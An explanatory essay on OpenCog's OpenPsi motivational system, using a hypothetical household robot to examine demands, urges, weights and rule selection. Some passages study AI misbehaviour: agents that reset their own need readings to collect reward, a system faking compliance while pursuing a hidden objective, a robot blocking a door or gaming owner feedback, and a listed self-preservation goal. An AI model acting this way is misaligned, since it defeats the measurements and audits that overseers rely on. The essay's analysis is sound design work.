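# Explicit Goals and the OpenPsi Motivational System in OpenCog

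## What OpenCog is and where its motivational system came from

OpenCog is an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the range of problems people handle. Ben Goertzel and his collaborators released its first code in 2008, and researchers and companies have since used parts of it for virtual pets, chatbots, humanoid robots and genomics. Its designers write the system's drives and goals as data in the same database that holds its beliefs. OpenPsi, the component that manages these drives and goals, adapts a theory of human motivation by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner.

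Anyone with access to that database can read the goals. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) observe in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* that in most conversational agents, any motivation is implicit in prompts or fine-tuning, so there are no stored goals to read. But a lot of processing takes place between a stored goal and an action, and the action can fail to match the goal.

### The AtomSpace

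The AtomSpace is a graph database that keeps its contents in a computer's working memory. Every entry is an Atom. According to the beginner's guide *Getting Oriented & Basic Concepts*, Atoms come in two basic kinds: nodes, which have a type and a name, and links, which have a type and a set of other Atoms they point to. To record that a sparrow is a bird, an example from *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019), a programmer creates a node for each and an inheritance link from sparrow to bird. Goals, rules and beliefs are all made of Atoms, and because links can point to other links, the database can hold statements about statements, such as the statement that a certain rule serves a certain goal.

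An Atom that represents a statement can carry a truth value, which is a pair of numbers. The strength is the probability that the statement holds, and the confidence reflects how much evidence supports that probability. In *how to best think of the 'confidence' in simple truth value*, Tamang (2017) asked OpenCog's mailing list how to picture confidence, and the developer Nil Geisweiller answered that it captures the spread of a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible values of the probability. Suppose a robot holds the rule that a greeting starts a conversation. Nine successes in ten tries and 900 in 1,000 both suggest a strength of about 0.9, but the larger sample gives a higher confidence because the true rate could well be 0.7 after ten tries and almost certainly isn't after 1,000.

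According to *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks*, the precise meaning of the two numbers depends on which inference rules the system is applying. This matters for goals because a strength of 0.9 on "keep people company" could mean that the goal is nearly satisfied or that it deserves heavy weight, and which one it means depends on the code that uses the number.

OpenCog's AtomSpace documentation describes Atoms as immutable and globally unique, meaning that only one copy of a given Atom ever exists and no process can edit it. Processes can, however, change the table of values attached to an Atom, which includes its truth value. A goal's wording therefore stays fixed for as long as its Atom exists, while the numbers that determine its influence can change. Someone who audits a system by listing its goal Atoms without their values would miss these changes.

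Several reasoning and learning processes share this store. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes each process as creating new nodes and links from those it finds, or changing the weights on existing ones. A pattern miner might find that people gather in the kitchen at noon and add an Atom recording this. PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks, OpenCog's system for reasoning under uncertainty) could then use that Atom to infer that going to the kitchen at noon serves the goal of company. Neither process needs to call the other. In their 2011 conference paper, *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of mutual help, which they call cognitive synergy, may serve as a foundation for AGI. The shared store also matters for goals, because any process that can write to it can alter the material from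 which the system chooses its actions.

The store does not hold everything that shapes behaviour. In 2017, some aspects of the cognitive processes existed as nodes and links, while others ran as external software. The plan was to move the core processes into the graph gradually. Someone inspecting the system at that time could read the goals as Atoms but had to read source code to understand some of what acted on them.

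### OpenCog, CogPrime and Hyperon

People use the name "OpenCog" loosely for three different things. OpenCog proper is software, made up of the AtomSpace and the tools around it. CogPrime is a cognitive design, an account of which kinds of memory, reasoning, learning and motivation a mind needs and how they fit together. Hyperon is the redesigned software that succeeds the original OpenCog.

Goertzel had been building such systems for a decade before OpenCog. His *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) dates Webmind to 1997–2001, the Novamente Cognition Engine to 2001–2008, and OpenCog to 2008–2021, followed by Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) explains how the design changed. Webmind was a population of software agents, each with its own functions, meant to run across the internet. Novamente instead had one central AtomSpace and a set of processes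 that operate on it, which suited ordinary computers better. The team then open-sourced significant portions of Novamente's code as OpenCog.

The CogPrime design, also called OpenCogPrime and PrimeAGI, is described in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, a 562-page book by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014). In this design, PLN reasons over declarative knowledge, an evolutionary method called MOSES learns procedures in the form of small programs, ECAN (Economic Attention Networks) allocates processing and memory, and drives and goals guide the whole system. The book describes far more than anyone has built and run. In *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel, Ke and colleagues describe the structures they expect to arise in a "completely implemented" system after suitable experience and education, and they support this expectation with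 a qualitative argument. A claim about CogPrime's goals may therefore concern the book, the code or both.

By about 2020 the old software had become hard to scale and hard to use, and some of its developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch. They now call the old version OpenCog Classic and the new one Hyperon. Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and adds a programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are part of the AtomSpace and work by rewriting other parts of it. If the AtomSpace contains the expression `(Sophia is a robot)`, the query `($x is a robot)` finds it and binds `$x` to Sophia. An inspector could query for every stored goal in the same way.

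MeTTa was invented partly for readability. Alexey Potapov, one of its developers, argues that the system can examine and reason about MeTTa code in the AtomSpace as knowledge, but can't do this with code written in Python. A system that can read its own rules as data can also rewrite them, and Goertzel and colleagues point out the implications for self-modifying code. Hyperon can make more of its decision-making visible than Classic did, and it also makes more of that process changeable.

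### From Psi theory to MetaMo

Dörner set out his Psi theory in books published in 1999 and 2002. It treats a mind as a system that keeps certain quantities within bounds, much as a body regulates its temperature. These quantities, such as energy and competence, are called demands, and an urge is the signal that grows as a demand moves away from its target range. The agent learns which situations relieve which urges, and those situations become its goals. Global settings called modulators change how the agent perceives, remembers and acts. One of them, the selection threshold, sets how hard it is for another goal to displace the current one. The theory describes emotions as characteristic configurations of the modulators and urges, and has no separate emotion module. It has many free parameters, and its quantitative statements seldom have experimental support, so anyone who implements it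 adopts its structure but has to choose most of the numbers.

Joscha Bach turned Dörner's theory into software. Dörner had written as a psychologist, and computer scientists had taken little notice. Bach's first version of MicroPsi, which *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) dates to 2003–2007, was a framework for simulating agents that explore virtual worlds. His project page describes MicroPsi as a more abstract and formal statement of the theory, with additional concepts for memory, attention and building categories. His 2009 book, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, explains the ideas at length.

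OpenPsi followed in 2011, when Zhenhua Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller brought the Psi model into OpenCog, first to control characters in a game world. In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) simulated the model and found what they call hints of phase transitions in its emotional changes, with a trigger followed by self-amplification and then settling. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2013) formalised part of Psi theory, borrowed some technical ideas from MicroPsi, and used the result to control a virtual robot in a video game. These studies examined the generation of emotion and its effects, but did not test whether an agent's conduct over months matches the goals in its database.

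MetaMo, which Ruiting Lian and Goertzel connected to OpenPsi in a 2025 conference paper, is a mathematical framework for motivation that changes over time. It treats goals and modulators as one joint state and adds a condition meant to keep small disturbances from growing into large ones. Above the ordinary goals it places two "overgoals": individuation, the pull towards a stable identity and safe limits, and transcendence, the pull towards exploration and change. These resemble ideas in David Weinbaum's 2018 thesis on open-ended intelligence, which Goertzel had discussed at length in the Hyperon paper. Weinbaum sees an intelligent system as a self-organising network in which goals arise for a while and may then dissolve. Goertzel accepts this for his own design, and intends Hyperon to pursue both the goals it represents explicitly and goals that arise implicitly from its dynamics.

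Most recently, Mikeda and Goertzel proposed a conversational version. They replace bodily needs with needs that fit dialogue, such as affiliation and the reduction of uncertainty, and they replace movements with acts such as clarifying, searching or staying silent. They keep needs and urges explicit, as in earlier versions. They describe their work as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system.

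### What still runs

OpenCog's database, the AtomSpace, is still maintained, but much of the software that once ran on top of it has been abandoned. OpenCog's main project page lists the AtomSpace as active, stable and supported as of 2025. Three people made 2,807 changes to its code in the year to January 2026, about four times the number of the year before, according to Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects.

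The same project page lists PLN, the rule engine that PLN needs, the attention system and the Ghost chatbot as "fossils", meaning experiments that validated some design ideas but proved unworkable. The AtomSpace documentation instead lists the rule engine among the half-dead projects that should still work. OpenPsi is in a repository that its maintainers declared obsolete as of 2021, where some tests fail and some code does not compile. In the notice on that repository, OpenCog describes OpenPsi as "a mashup of two unrelated ideas", a general rule-based system for selecting actions and a model of human psychological states, and lists separating them as a task still to be done. A system can use the action selector without the psychological model, so anyone who reviews an OpenPsi system should ask which of the two they are looking at.

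Work on the successor continues at SingularityNET, which develops Hyperon. In August, Goertzel (2025) presented Hyperon as a practical path to beneficial AGI in *OpenCog Hyperon*. A note on the Hyperon forum, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, points to a public repository with MetaMo code and user documentation.

All of these are research systems of modest capability. OpenCog's maintainers describe the contents of the old repository as very far from AGI. The arguments for and against explicit goals in OpenCog therefore rest mostly on design documents, source code and small experiments. These show fairly well how a goal system is supposed to work, but they are poor evidence of how one would behave after a year of use in a home.

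### The robot that stays near its charger

Suppose the designers of a household robot with OpenPsi-style goals store the top-level goal "keep people company", and one of the robot's demands is to keep its battery level within a target range. After a month, the owner checks the logs and finds that the robot spends most of the day within two metres of its charger. The owner then opens the AtomSpace and finds the top-level goal still worded exactly as the designers wrote it.

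Ordinary causes could produce this without any change to the top-level goal or any deceit. The energy urge may rise so steeply that it outweighs every other urge once the battery falls below 80%. The selection threshold may be so high that a robot keeps charging long after the need has passed. Or the robot may have learnt, correctly, that people often walk past the charger, adopted "stay near the charger" as a subgoal of company, and kept it after the family rearranged the room.

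The robot's *stated goals* are the goals a person can read in its stored data. Its *effective motivation* is what its choices tend to bring about across situations, regardless of its stated goals. An observer learns very little about this motivation when the robot sits at its charger with a flat battery, but a lot if it follows the charger when the owner moves it and stays there with a full battery while somebody calls from the next room.

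*Drift* is a growing gap between the stated goals and the effective motivation, or an unintended change in the stated goals themselves. If the robot stayed by its charger from the first day, the designers set it up badly, and there is a gap but no drift. If it kept people company in the first week and did so less each week after, that is drift. If a learning process lowered the importance stored with the goal of keeping people company, the stated goals have drifted, even though the robot may follow them faithfully.

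A defender of explicit goals could reply that the energy demand is also in the database, so a careful reader would have predicted this behavior. I think that reply holds for the steep energy urge, provided the weights and the urge formula are also open to inspection, because the owner read one goal and should have read the whole set. It works less well for the selection threshold. Mikeda and Goertzel regard it as a crucial property of OpenPsi that modulators do not directly rewrite goals, so needs determine what an agent pursues and modulators affect only how it does so. But a persistence setting, which affects only the "how", is enough to keep this robot at its charger all afternoon.

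Mikeda and Goertzel also raise the worse possibility that a system might learn to simulate compliance while optimising a hidden objective. They propose keeping the system's constraints and the records of its states and actions open to audit. They report no test of this proposal, which can work only if the recorded variables drive the system's choices. They do require motivational state to consist of persistent variables that causally constrain which action the system selects, rather than text in which it describes itself. The robot's owner can begin to check this by raising the stored weight on company and seeing whether the robot leaves the charger.

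## Writing down the demands and the top-level goals

The designers of the household robot have to decide what it should regulate before giving it tasks. They choose its demands and give each one a target range, a weight, and a goal, such as keeping the battery charged. These settings affect one another, so the owner can understand each one correctly and still misjudge which demand will take priority. Each demand also depends on a measurement, which may not match what the demand's name suggests.

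### From a demand to a satisfaction signal

Psi theory models a demand as a leaky tank. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) simulates agents with five such demands, and each tank has a current value and a set value. The tank drains over time, and when the two values differ, the agent acts to reduce the difference. A battery fits this model well, and so does company, if an hour alone lowers the level and a conversation raises it.

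In his slides, Bach defines a drive as a demand plus an urge indicator, and a motive as an urge plus a goal situation, which the agent associates with relief of that urge. When the robot's battery runs low, the energy urge rises, and the goal situation is standing on the charger. Once the robot docks, a change indicator detects the rising battery level and produces a positive satisfaction signal. If the level falls, the signal is negative. These signals strengthen or weaken the link between the urge and the situation, which is how the agent learns its goals.

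The word "goal" therefore means different things in the designs that OpenPsi combines. *A Motivational System for Cognitive AI* (Bach, 2011) describes an agent that starts with a finite set of pre-defined drives and establishes its own goals through reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. In CogPrime, the programmers write the top-level goals themselves. A goal such as "keep energy within its range" mixes the two approaches, because the designers write it but its content is a demand.

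OpenPsi's developers encountered this ambiguity too. After *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand* (CICS-Oleg, 2018) reported that some OpenPsi examples no longer worked, one developer suggested replacing "demand" with "goal" in the action-selection code. Another used "demands" for tasks such as raising a hand. Anyone inspecting an old OpenPsi system should therefore check whether a "demand" is a regulated quantity or a task.

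### Lists of demands and goals

Bach lists eight demands in three groups. The physiological demands are food, water and integrity, meaning an undamaged body. The social demands are affiliation, or acceptance by a group, and internal legitimacy, or living up to norms the agent has internalized. The cognitive demands are competence, the reduction of uncertainty, and aesthetics. Competence covers both skill at a particular problem and a general ability to satisfy demands. The demand to reduce uncertainty leads the agent to seek novelty.

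Survival is not on the list. Bach expects an agent to seek its own survival implicitly if it looks for food, rest and healing, and escapes from danger. A designer who copies his scheme therefore gets some self-preservation even though the database contains no explicit survival goal.

OpenPsi gives designers a form for their demands but lets them choose which demands to include, so they do not have to use this list. Mikeda and Goertzel, for example, substitute needs suited to dialogue. A household robot could easily have demands for energy and competence, but a demand for water would not fit it.

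CogPrime's examples of top-level goals are of another kind. For a robot in a preschool, Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime Overview*, suggests pleasing the teacher, learning new information and skills, and protecting the robot's body. He gives a much more ambitious list in an essay for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as a first approximation for an advanced OpenCog system:

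- joy, the pleasure of sentient beings across the universe;
- growth, the creation of new patterns throughout the universe;
- choice, the degree to which sentient beings appear able to choose;
- continuity, the persistence of patterns over time;
- novelty, the new information in the system's perceptions, actions and thoughts;
- human pleasure and fulfilment;
- human pleasure with the system itself;
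- self-preservation.

Goertzel intends continuity to offset growth, and the balance between them helps determine how conservative the system is. Unlike Bach, he lists self-preservation as an explicit goal. He notes that it is a subtle goal for software that can be copied, and suggests that the survival of minds descended from the current one might count as self-preservation.

All eight of Bach's demands describe the agent's condition, while most of Goertzel's goals describe the condition of the world. Even a modest goal stored under the name "company" could be of either kind. If it is the robot's own demand, as affiliation is for Bach's agents, the robot can satisfy it by sitting beside someone who would rather be alone. If the goal is for people to enjoy the robot's company, the same visit is a failure.

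### The robot's starting numbers

Suppose the robot has three demands, energy, company and novelty, each with a reading between 0 and 1. A simple formula sets the urge equal to the weight times the distance between the reading and the target range:

$$u = w \times \max(l - x,\ 0,\ x - h)$$

Here $x$ is the reading, $l$ and $h$ are the lower and upper ends of the range, and $w$ is the weight. Inside the range, the distance and the urge are both zero.

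| Demand | Reading | Target range | Weight | Distance to range | Urge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Company | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If the robot acts on its largest urge, it goes to its charger.

Researchers in homeostatic reinforcement learning use nearly the same construction. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines a drive as a quantity such as the distance between the agent's internal state and a set point, and makes the reward proportional to how much that drive falls from one step to the next. When the robot charges from 0.3 to 0.5, its energy urge falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the satisfaction signal is 0.2. If the battery then drains back to 0.3, the signal is −0.2.

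The gains and losses cancel in such a reward, so its total over an episode equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, as *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes. The robot's three urges add up to 0.45, so its total reward can never exceed 0.45, however long it runs.

That limit holds only if gains and losses count equally. Bach varies them to model personality. An extravert, for example, gets a strong gain from affiliation and loses it quickly. Suppose the robot's designers count each rise in company at full value and each fall at half. Every time company drops by 0.2 below its range and then recovers, the robot loses 0.1 and gains 0.2. A learning process that maximises the total would then favour letting company fall so that the robot could raise it again. That preference would not appear among the goals, because it comes from two multipliers in the reward code.

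Designers must also decide whether a demand above its range should produce an urge, because the range alone doesn't specify this. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes returning to a set point from reducing a shortage, since an animal that has eaten plenty does not try to make itself hungry again. Under the formula above, a company reading of 0.9 produces an urge of 0.1, and the robot withdraws from the family. This is sensible if the designers chose 0.8 as the upper limit to stop the robot from pestering people. If they only meant that 0.8 is plenty, they should drop the $x - h$ term.

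### Keeping a quantity in range or maximising it

In Psi theory, the system regulates its demands, whereas the goals on Goertzel's IEET list are to maximise joy, growth and choice. He contrasts these goals with that of a thermostat, which keeps a temperature within bounds. He means his goals to point the system's activity in informally specified directions, and does not expect them to direct its behaviour precisely. OpenPsi thus combines two traditions that differ on whether a goal can ever be completed.

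An agent can maximise its reward while regulating everything else, so the word "maximising" can mislead here. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows formally that maximising a reward defined as drive reduction is equivalent to minimising the deviation from set points. The important question for the designers is whether the robot stops gaining reward from more company or novelty above some level.

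Having such a level may make a system safer. *Satisfied, Not Solving* cites earlier proposals that bounded objectives are safer to optimise because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. With a range of 0.5 to 0.9, a robot that has seen enough new things has no reason to look for more. A robot told to maximise novelty would still have a reason to go through the cupboards at night, even with a reading of 0.95.

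Ranges have their own drawbacks. A company reading of 0.6 is within the range, so the robot has no urge for company, even when a child calls from the next room. The designers may well have wanted the robot to answer every call, and a range is a poor way to express that. A range also limits how much reward the robot can gain, but not what it does to gain it. If the reading falls to 0.45 as the family is leaving for work, the robot could bring it back into range by blocking the front door. To rule that out, the designers need another demand that blocking the door would frustrate, or a restriction on the robot's actions.

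### How weights settle conflicts

The robot's demands for energy and company have the same weight, 1.0, but energy can take higher priority because the lower end of each demand's range also limits how large its urge can become. An empty battery produces an urge of 0.7, while a complete absence of people produces 0.5. The urge for novelty can reach at most 0.25, so any energy reading below 0.45 produces a stronger urge than novelty ever can.

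*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes MicroPsi's needs as acting at the same time with individual weights, rather than in the order proposed by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, in which basic needs take precedence, so energy does not always come first. Suppose the battery is at 0.3 and nobody has been home all day, so company has fallen to 0. The company urge is 0.5 and the energy urge is 0.4, so the robot looks for people even though its battery is low. Raising the weight on energy to 1.3 lifts its urge to 0.52, and the robot goes to the charger first. At a charge of 0.35, however, the energy urge would be 0.455, and the robot would look for people first again. Because a weight puts energy first only for some pairs of readings, the designers need an explicit rule of precedence to guarantee that the robot charges first whenever its battery is low.

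With the starting numbers, if the novelty reading stays at 0.4, the energy urge falls to 0.05 when the battery reaches 0.65, which ties it with novelty. A robot that always follows its largest urge would leave the charger just after that, before energy has entered its target range. Its battery would soon drain enough to send it back, and it could go back and forth repeatedly. The selection threshold, one of the modulators, exists partly to prevent this. Bach also takes opportunity and the expected chance of success into account when selecting a motive, so the largest urge does not automatically determine the choice.

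Designers can also let demands interact in the reward itself. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with certain drive functions, one unmet drive reduces the value of relieving another. For example, with an unweighted straight-line distance, if energy is 0.4 below its range and novelty is 0.1 below, the total distance is about 0.412. Removing the novelty shortage lowers it to 0.4, a reward of only 0.012. If energy were in range, the same step would give a reward of 0.1. The robot would therefore get very little reward for exploring while its battery was low, without designers having to change any weights.

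A long list of goals makes conflicts more frequent and the weights harder to interpret. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* describes MicroPsi's set of needs as minimal and orthogonal, meaning no need duplicates another. Goertzel's eight goals overlap. A person's delight with the system counts toward joy, human pleasure and fulfilment, and human pleasure with the system. If all eight goals had equal weights, three eighths of the total weight would respond to that delight. Someone who looked only at the one-eighth weight on "human pleasure with the system" would underestimate how strongly the system was set up to please the people around it.

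A short list avoids some of this but leaves the robot with more to learn. Without a demand for integrity, the robot has to discover for itself that falling downstairs makes its demands for energy and company harder to satisfy. The designers would probably prefer to add a demand for integrity.

If two goals need the same arm, weights can determine which goes first but cannot make the actions compatible. In the discussion that CICS-Oleg started, the developer who signs as linas wrote that OpenPsi had difficulty when a system had to do several tasks at once. A robot can stand on one leg and rub its belly because the two tasks are easy to separate, but it cannot so easily raise its hand and scratch its knee.

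### Who chooses the numbers

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that in AI research an engineer provides the reward function, while homeostatic theories trace an animal's goals to its body's need to keep essential variables within viable bounds, and attribute the set points to evolution. A robot has no evolutionary history, so designers who adopt the homeostatic form still need another way to choose the set points.

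*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* describes homeostatic parameters as fundamental to the agent's viability. Energy fits this description, since a robot with a flat battery stops working. The designers can set the lower limit for energy by measuring how long a charge lasts and how far away the charger is. They have no comparable measurements for company, because the robot runs well with no people around. The range of 0.5 to 0.8 is therefore a judgement about how much attention a family wants. A couple with a new baby and a widower living alone would probably choose different ranges.

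In Goertzel's essay, human programmers supply the initial top-level goals, and experiments with early systems are meant to determine much of their content. He admits that his list closely matches his own values, and expects different weightings to produce systems with different politics. The same issue arises on a smaller scale with the household robot. If the manufacturer sets the weight on "people's pleasure with the robot", it has a commercial interest in a high number, though the owner can at least see that number in the database.

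OpenPsi's designers had little guidance on any of this. In November 2018, linas wrote that he knew of no adequate documentation explaining what OpenPsi was, how it worked or how to use it. He had earlier called OpenPsi "very naive" as a model of human psychology. Someone setting up such a system would do better to treat the first numbers as guesses and work out by hand which urge wins in a dozen situations before running it.

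### What the company reading measures

The database entry for company holds a name and some numbers, but a program has to produce the reading. Goertzel describes a type of Atom for this purpose, the GroundedPredicateNode, which ties a predicate to a program that evaluates its truth. Suppose the designers write a program that calculates the share of the past hour in which the robot detected a face or a voice within three metres. This is a reasonable choice because it takes little computation and, on an ordinary day, the result rises and falls with real company.

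One evening the owner feels ill and goes to bed upstairs, leaving the television on. The company reading has fallen to 0.2, which gives an urge of 0.3. The robot rolls into the living room, where the television constantly shows faces and plays voices. Within half an hour the reading has passed 0.5 and the urge has dropped to zero. The satisfaction signals add up to 0.3, the same total as if the robot had sat with the owner. The robot now associates the television with relief of its company urge, and it may learn to switch the television on if it can operate the remote control.

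The stored goal and its weight stay the same, and the log records the demand as satisfied. The opposite error can also occur if the owner sits beside the robot, reading silently with their back to the camera. The demand's measured satisfaction then falls, and the robot starts interrupting.

Psi theory has the same problem, because it also defines the social demand through signals. In Bach's account, "legitimacy signals" raise affiliation and "anti-legitimacy signals" lower it, which lets a group reward or punish a member without giving or taking anything material. A compliment can serve as a legitimacy signal whether or not the speaker means it. People can be misled in the same way, but they have other ways to find out who their friends are.

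In the television case, the robot comes across a bad measurement by accident. An agent can also interfere with the measurement directly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* studies agents that had a bounded, homeostatic reward and could reset their own need readings. Across several tasks, the agents used the reset instead of doing the task. The reset changed the need state that the reward function read, not the function itself. The experimenters had put the reset within the agents' reach, so we can't infer from the result how often a robot would find such a shortcut in an ordinary house. But the result gives us less reason to hope that a target range is enough to prevent tampering, since an agent can tamper to reach a modest target as well as an extreme one.

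Goertzel expects that an exact formula for a goal like novelty will often be intractable, so the system will develop approximations for particular situations and pursue those instead. If the approximations are bad, the system may "delude itself that it is experiencing novelty", and may also use them to conclude that improving its estimates would gain it nothing. He does not think that reserving a fixed amount of effort for improvement solves this, because the system's existing subgoals will still influence how it tries to improve.

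He answers that designers should usually state top-level goals in natural language, and instruct the system to treat the wording as a pointer to concepts in human culture and not to put too much weight on the exact words. He says the system should then learn what those concepts mean through rich joint activity with people, with praise and correction as only one part of it.

This would help with the television, because a system that had learned what people mean by company would know that a newsreader doesn't provide any. But it would still have to estimate whether anyone was providing company at a given moment, and that estimate could be wrong. The instruction not to obsess over wording has the same problem, since the system has to judge whether it is following that instruction. Goertzel presents his answer as a design intention and concedes that the same flexibility could lead a system away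 from its top-level goals in unexpected ways.

The robot's designers can take some more modest precautions. They can store the measuring program beside the goal, with a plain description, so that the owner reads "face or voice within three metres" as well as "company". They can add a heat sensor so that the television doesn't count as company, though the cat still might. And they can ask the family once a week whether the robot has been good company, but keep the answers out of the reading that the robot tries to raise. Otherwise, the robot could satisfy its demand by learning to get more favourable answers.

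## Tying goals to actions and choosing between rules

OpenPsi stores information about how to satisfy an urge, such as how to charge a battery when the robot needs energy, in psi-rules that are separate from the urge itself. Each rule links an action in a given context to a goal it tends to achieve. The robot repeatedly weighs the rules that apply to its situation and picks one, partly at random. Its stored goals affect only some of the numbers used in that choice, so a robot with good goals and accurate measurements can still choose the wrong actions for hours.

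### What a psi-rule contains

In plain notation, the robot's rule for charging could look like this:

```
context      the robot knows where its charger is, and the path is clear
action       drive to the charger and dock
goal         keep energy within its range
truth value  strength 0.9, confidence 0.8
```

Formally, the rule is an implication in which the context and action together imply the goal. The context consists of statements the system can check, and the action is a program that runs the motors. Here, a strength of 0.9 means docking restores the battery about nine times in ten. The urge represents how badly the robot needs energy, which does not affect the rule's strength or confidence.

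OpenPsi's rule format put the context and the action together in an AndLink, which is unordered. ferrouswheel (2019), in *Change OpenPsi rule definition*, pointed out that someone querying the AtomSpace could not tell which was which, because OpenPsi kept that information in a separate index. Geisweiller suggested marking the action with a "do" predicate, an idea he took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing an event from bringing it about. That distinction also matters for a robot that learns its own rules, because its battery level may rise whenever the light on the dock is on, even though switching on the light would not charge it.

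A rule also needs to indicate how long its action takes to work. When Vepstas (2016), in *OpenPsi review*, asked his colleagues to firm up the format, Geisweiller replied with a version that includes a time window. In his example, if a face is in front of the robot and the robot starts interacting with it, the goal should follow between 1 and 20 seconds later, with a strength of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.8. That window would be too short for charging, because a system that checked the battery 20 seconds after docking would conclude that docking hardly ever works. Geisweiller wrote in the same thread that nobody had yet coded any rules for reasoning about time.

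Vepstas (linas on GitHub) also posted a rule from the robot's chat system. Its context is someone saying "I am an astronaut" while the topic is astronauts. Its action is to ask what missions the person has been on and record "astronaut" as their job and the topic. Its goal is called "AIML chat subsystem goal", after a markup language for scripted chatbots. The rule has a strength of 1 and a confidence of about 0.56. The strength looks like a default value, since it's hard to see how anyone would measure whether the question had achieved that goal.

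The chat system had almost 200,000 rules, most of them roughly similar to this one. A reader could tell from the goal alone that the designers wanted the robot to chat, but not what it would say, because almost everything specific about its conversation was in the contexts and actions.

### One decision cycle

For the household robot, a cycle could run as follows:

1. The robot reads its sensors and updates its demands. With the readings from the previous section, its urge is 0.4 for energy, 0 for company and 0.05 for novelty.
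2. It checks which rules have a context that holds. A visitor has just arrived and the path to the charger is clear, so "go to charger" and "follow visitor" both apply. The second rule serves the goal of keeping novelty within its range.
3. It calculates a weight for each of these rules.
4. It picks one at random, with a higher chance for a higher weight.
5. It runs that rule's action.
6. It measures its demands again and adjusts the rule's truth value.

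Steps 2 to 5 follow another developer's account of the software in the discussion ferrouswheel started. The last step comes from Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, which describes reinforcement as updating the truth values of these implications. Suppose a chair blocks the dock and the robot fails to charge. If the strength is a simple success rate, this failure lowers it from 0.9 to 0.82 after ten earlier attempts, but only to 0.899 after 1,000. A robot with long experience of one layout would therefore need many failures before its rules reflected a rearranged room.

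Checking contexts can take a long time. Vepstas reported that evaluating the 200,000 chat rules took 15 minutes on a laptop he described as underpowered, or about 4.5 milliseconds a rule. Chat had a shortcut, because the system could look up the rules that matched the sentence it had just received. He wanted something similar for the other parts of a context. Geisweiller suggested considering only rules that currently held enough attention, but Vepstas asked how the attention system could pick those out of the 200,000. A rule that the shortcut misses cannot be selected, even if its goal is urgent.

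The situation can also change between the check and the action. In Geisweiller's example, the system has full confidence in a sensor reading when it arrives and a confidence of 0.9 two seconds later. He admitted that acting on the older reading takes a leap of faith, but said people often do the same. A charger will probably still be there after two seconds, but a visitor walking to another room may not be.

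According to *World Models* (2016), a draft about how OpenCog represents a robot and its surroundings, OpenPsi applied its rules one at a time, but an action often involves several movements. Vepstas wanted a robot to answer a kind remark by raising its arm, waving and saying "you're welcome". The robot has to raise its arm before it waves, but it can speak while it moves, so he concluded that all three belonged in a single rule. The programmer then decides the order of the steps, and the robot's urges don't influence them.

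Long actions are risky if the robot must finish each one before starting another cycle. For example, "follow visitor until they leave" could drain its battery before the energy rule could be selected again. To avoid this, Geisweiller proposed that the system start a long action, record only that the launch had succeeded, and carry on. But "success" would then mean only that the robot had begun to follow the visitor, so a log of successful actions would not be evidence that it had achieved any of its goals.

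### Weighing two rules

The developer's account in ferrouswheel's discussion lists four inputs to a rule's weight:

- whether its context holds;
- its truth value;
- its short-term importance (STI), the amount of attention currency the rule holds at that moment;
- the urges of the goals it can serve.

OpenPsi's documentation assumed that an action listed under several goals helps all of them whenever it runs. *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* (2019) disputes this.

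The account does not give a formula for combining the inputs. Multiplying them is a simplification, and the version here uses only the strength from the truth value and leaves out the confidence:

$$\text{weight} = \text{context} \times \text{strength} \times \text{urge} \times \text{STI}$$

The visitor has just arrived, so suppose the rule about following visitors has a high STI and the charging rule has a low one.

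| Rule | Context | Strength | Urge | STI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to charger | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.072 |
| Follow visitor | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.036 |

If the chance of selection is proportional to the weight, the robot goes to its charger with probability 0.072/0.108, or two-thirds. The urge for energy is eight times the urge for novelty, but the charging rule gets only twice the weight. With equal STI on both rules, the robot would charge nine times in ten. If the charging rule's STI fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the two rules would have equal chances, even though the robot's goals, beliefs and battery level had not changed.

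The goal list therefore determines only one of the four factors, the urge, and the owner needs current sensor readings to calculate it. The context depends on perception, the strength on experience and the STI on attention. The robot multiplies the four factors to get each rule's weight, then chooses between the rules partly by chance. With an empty battery, the energy urge is 0.7 and the charging rule's weight rises to 0.126, but the robot would still follow the visitor two times in nine.

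An owner who logged all four factors could work out the odds, but not the outcome of a particular draw. Seeing the robot follow a visitor once is therefore weak evidence about what it is set up to do. If the robot faced this same choice 15 times, following the visitor 5 times would match the weights, while following 14 times would give the owner reason to suspect that something else was driving the choice.

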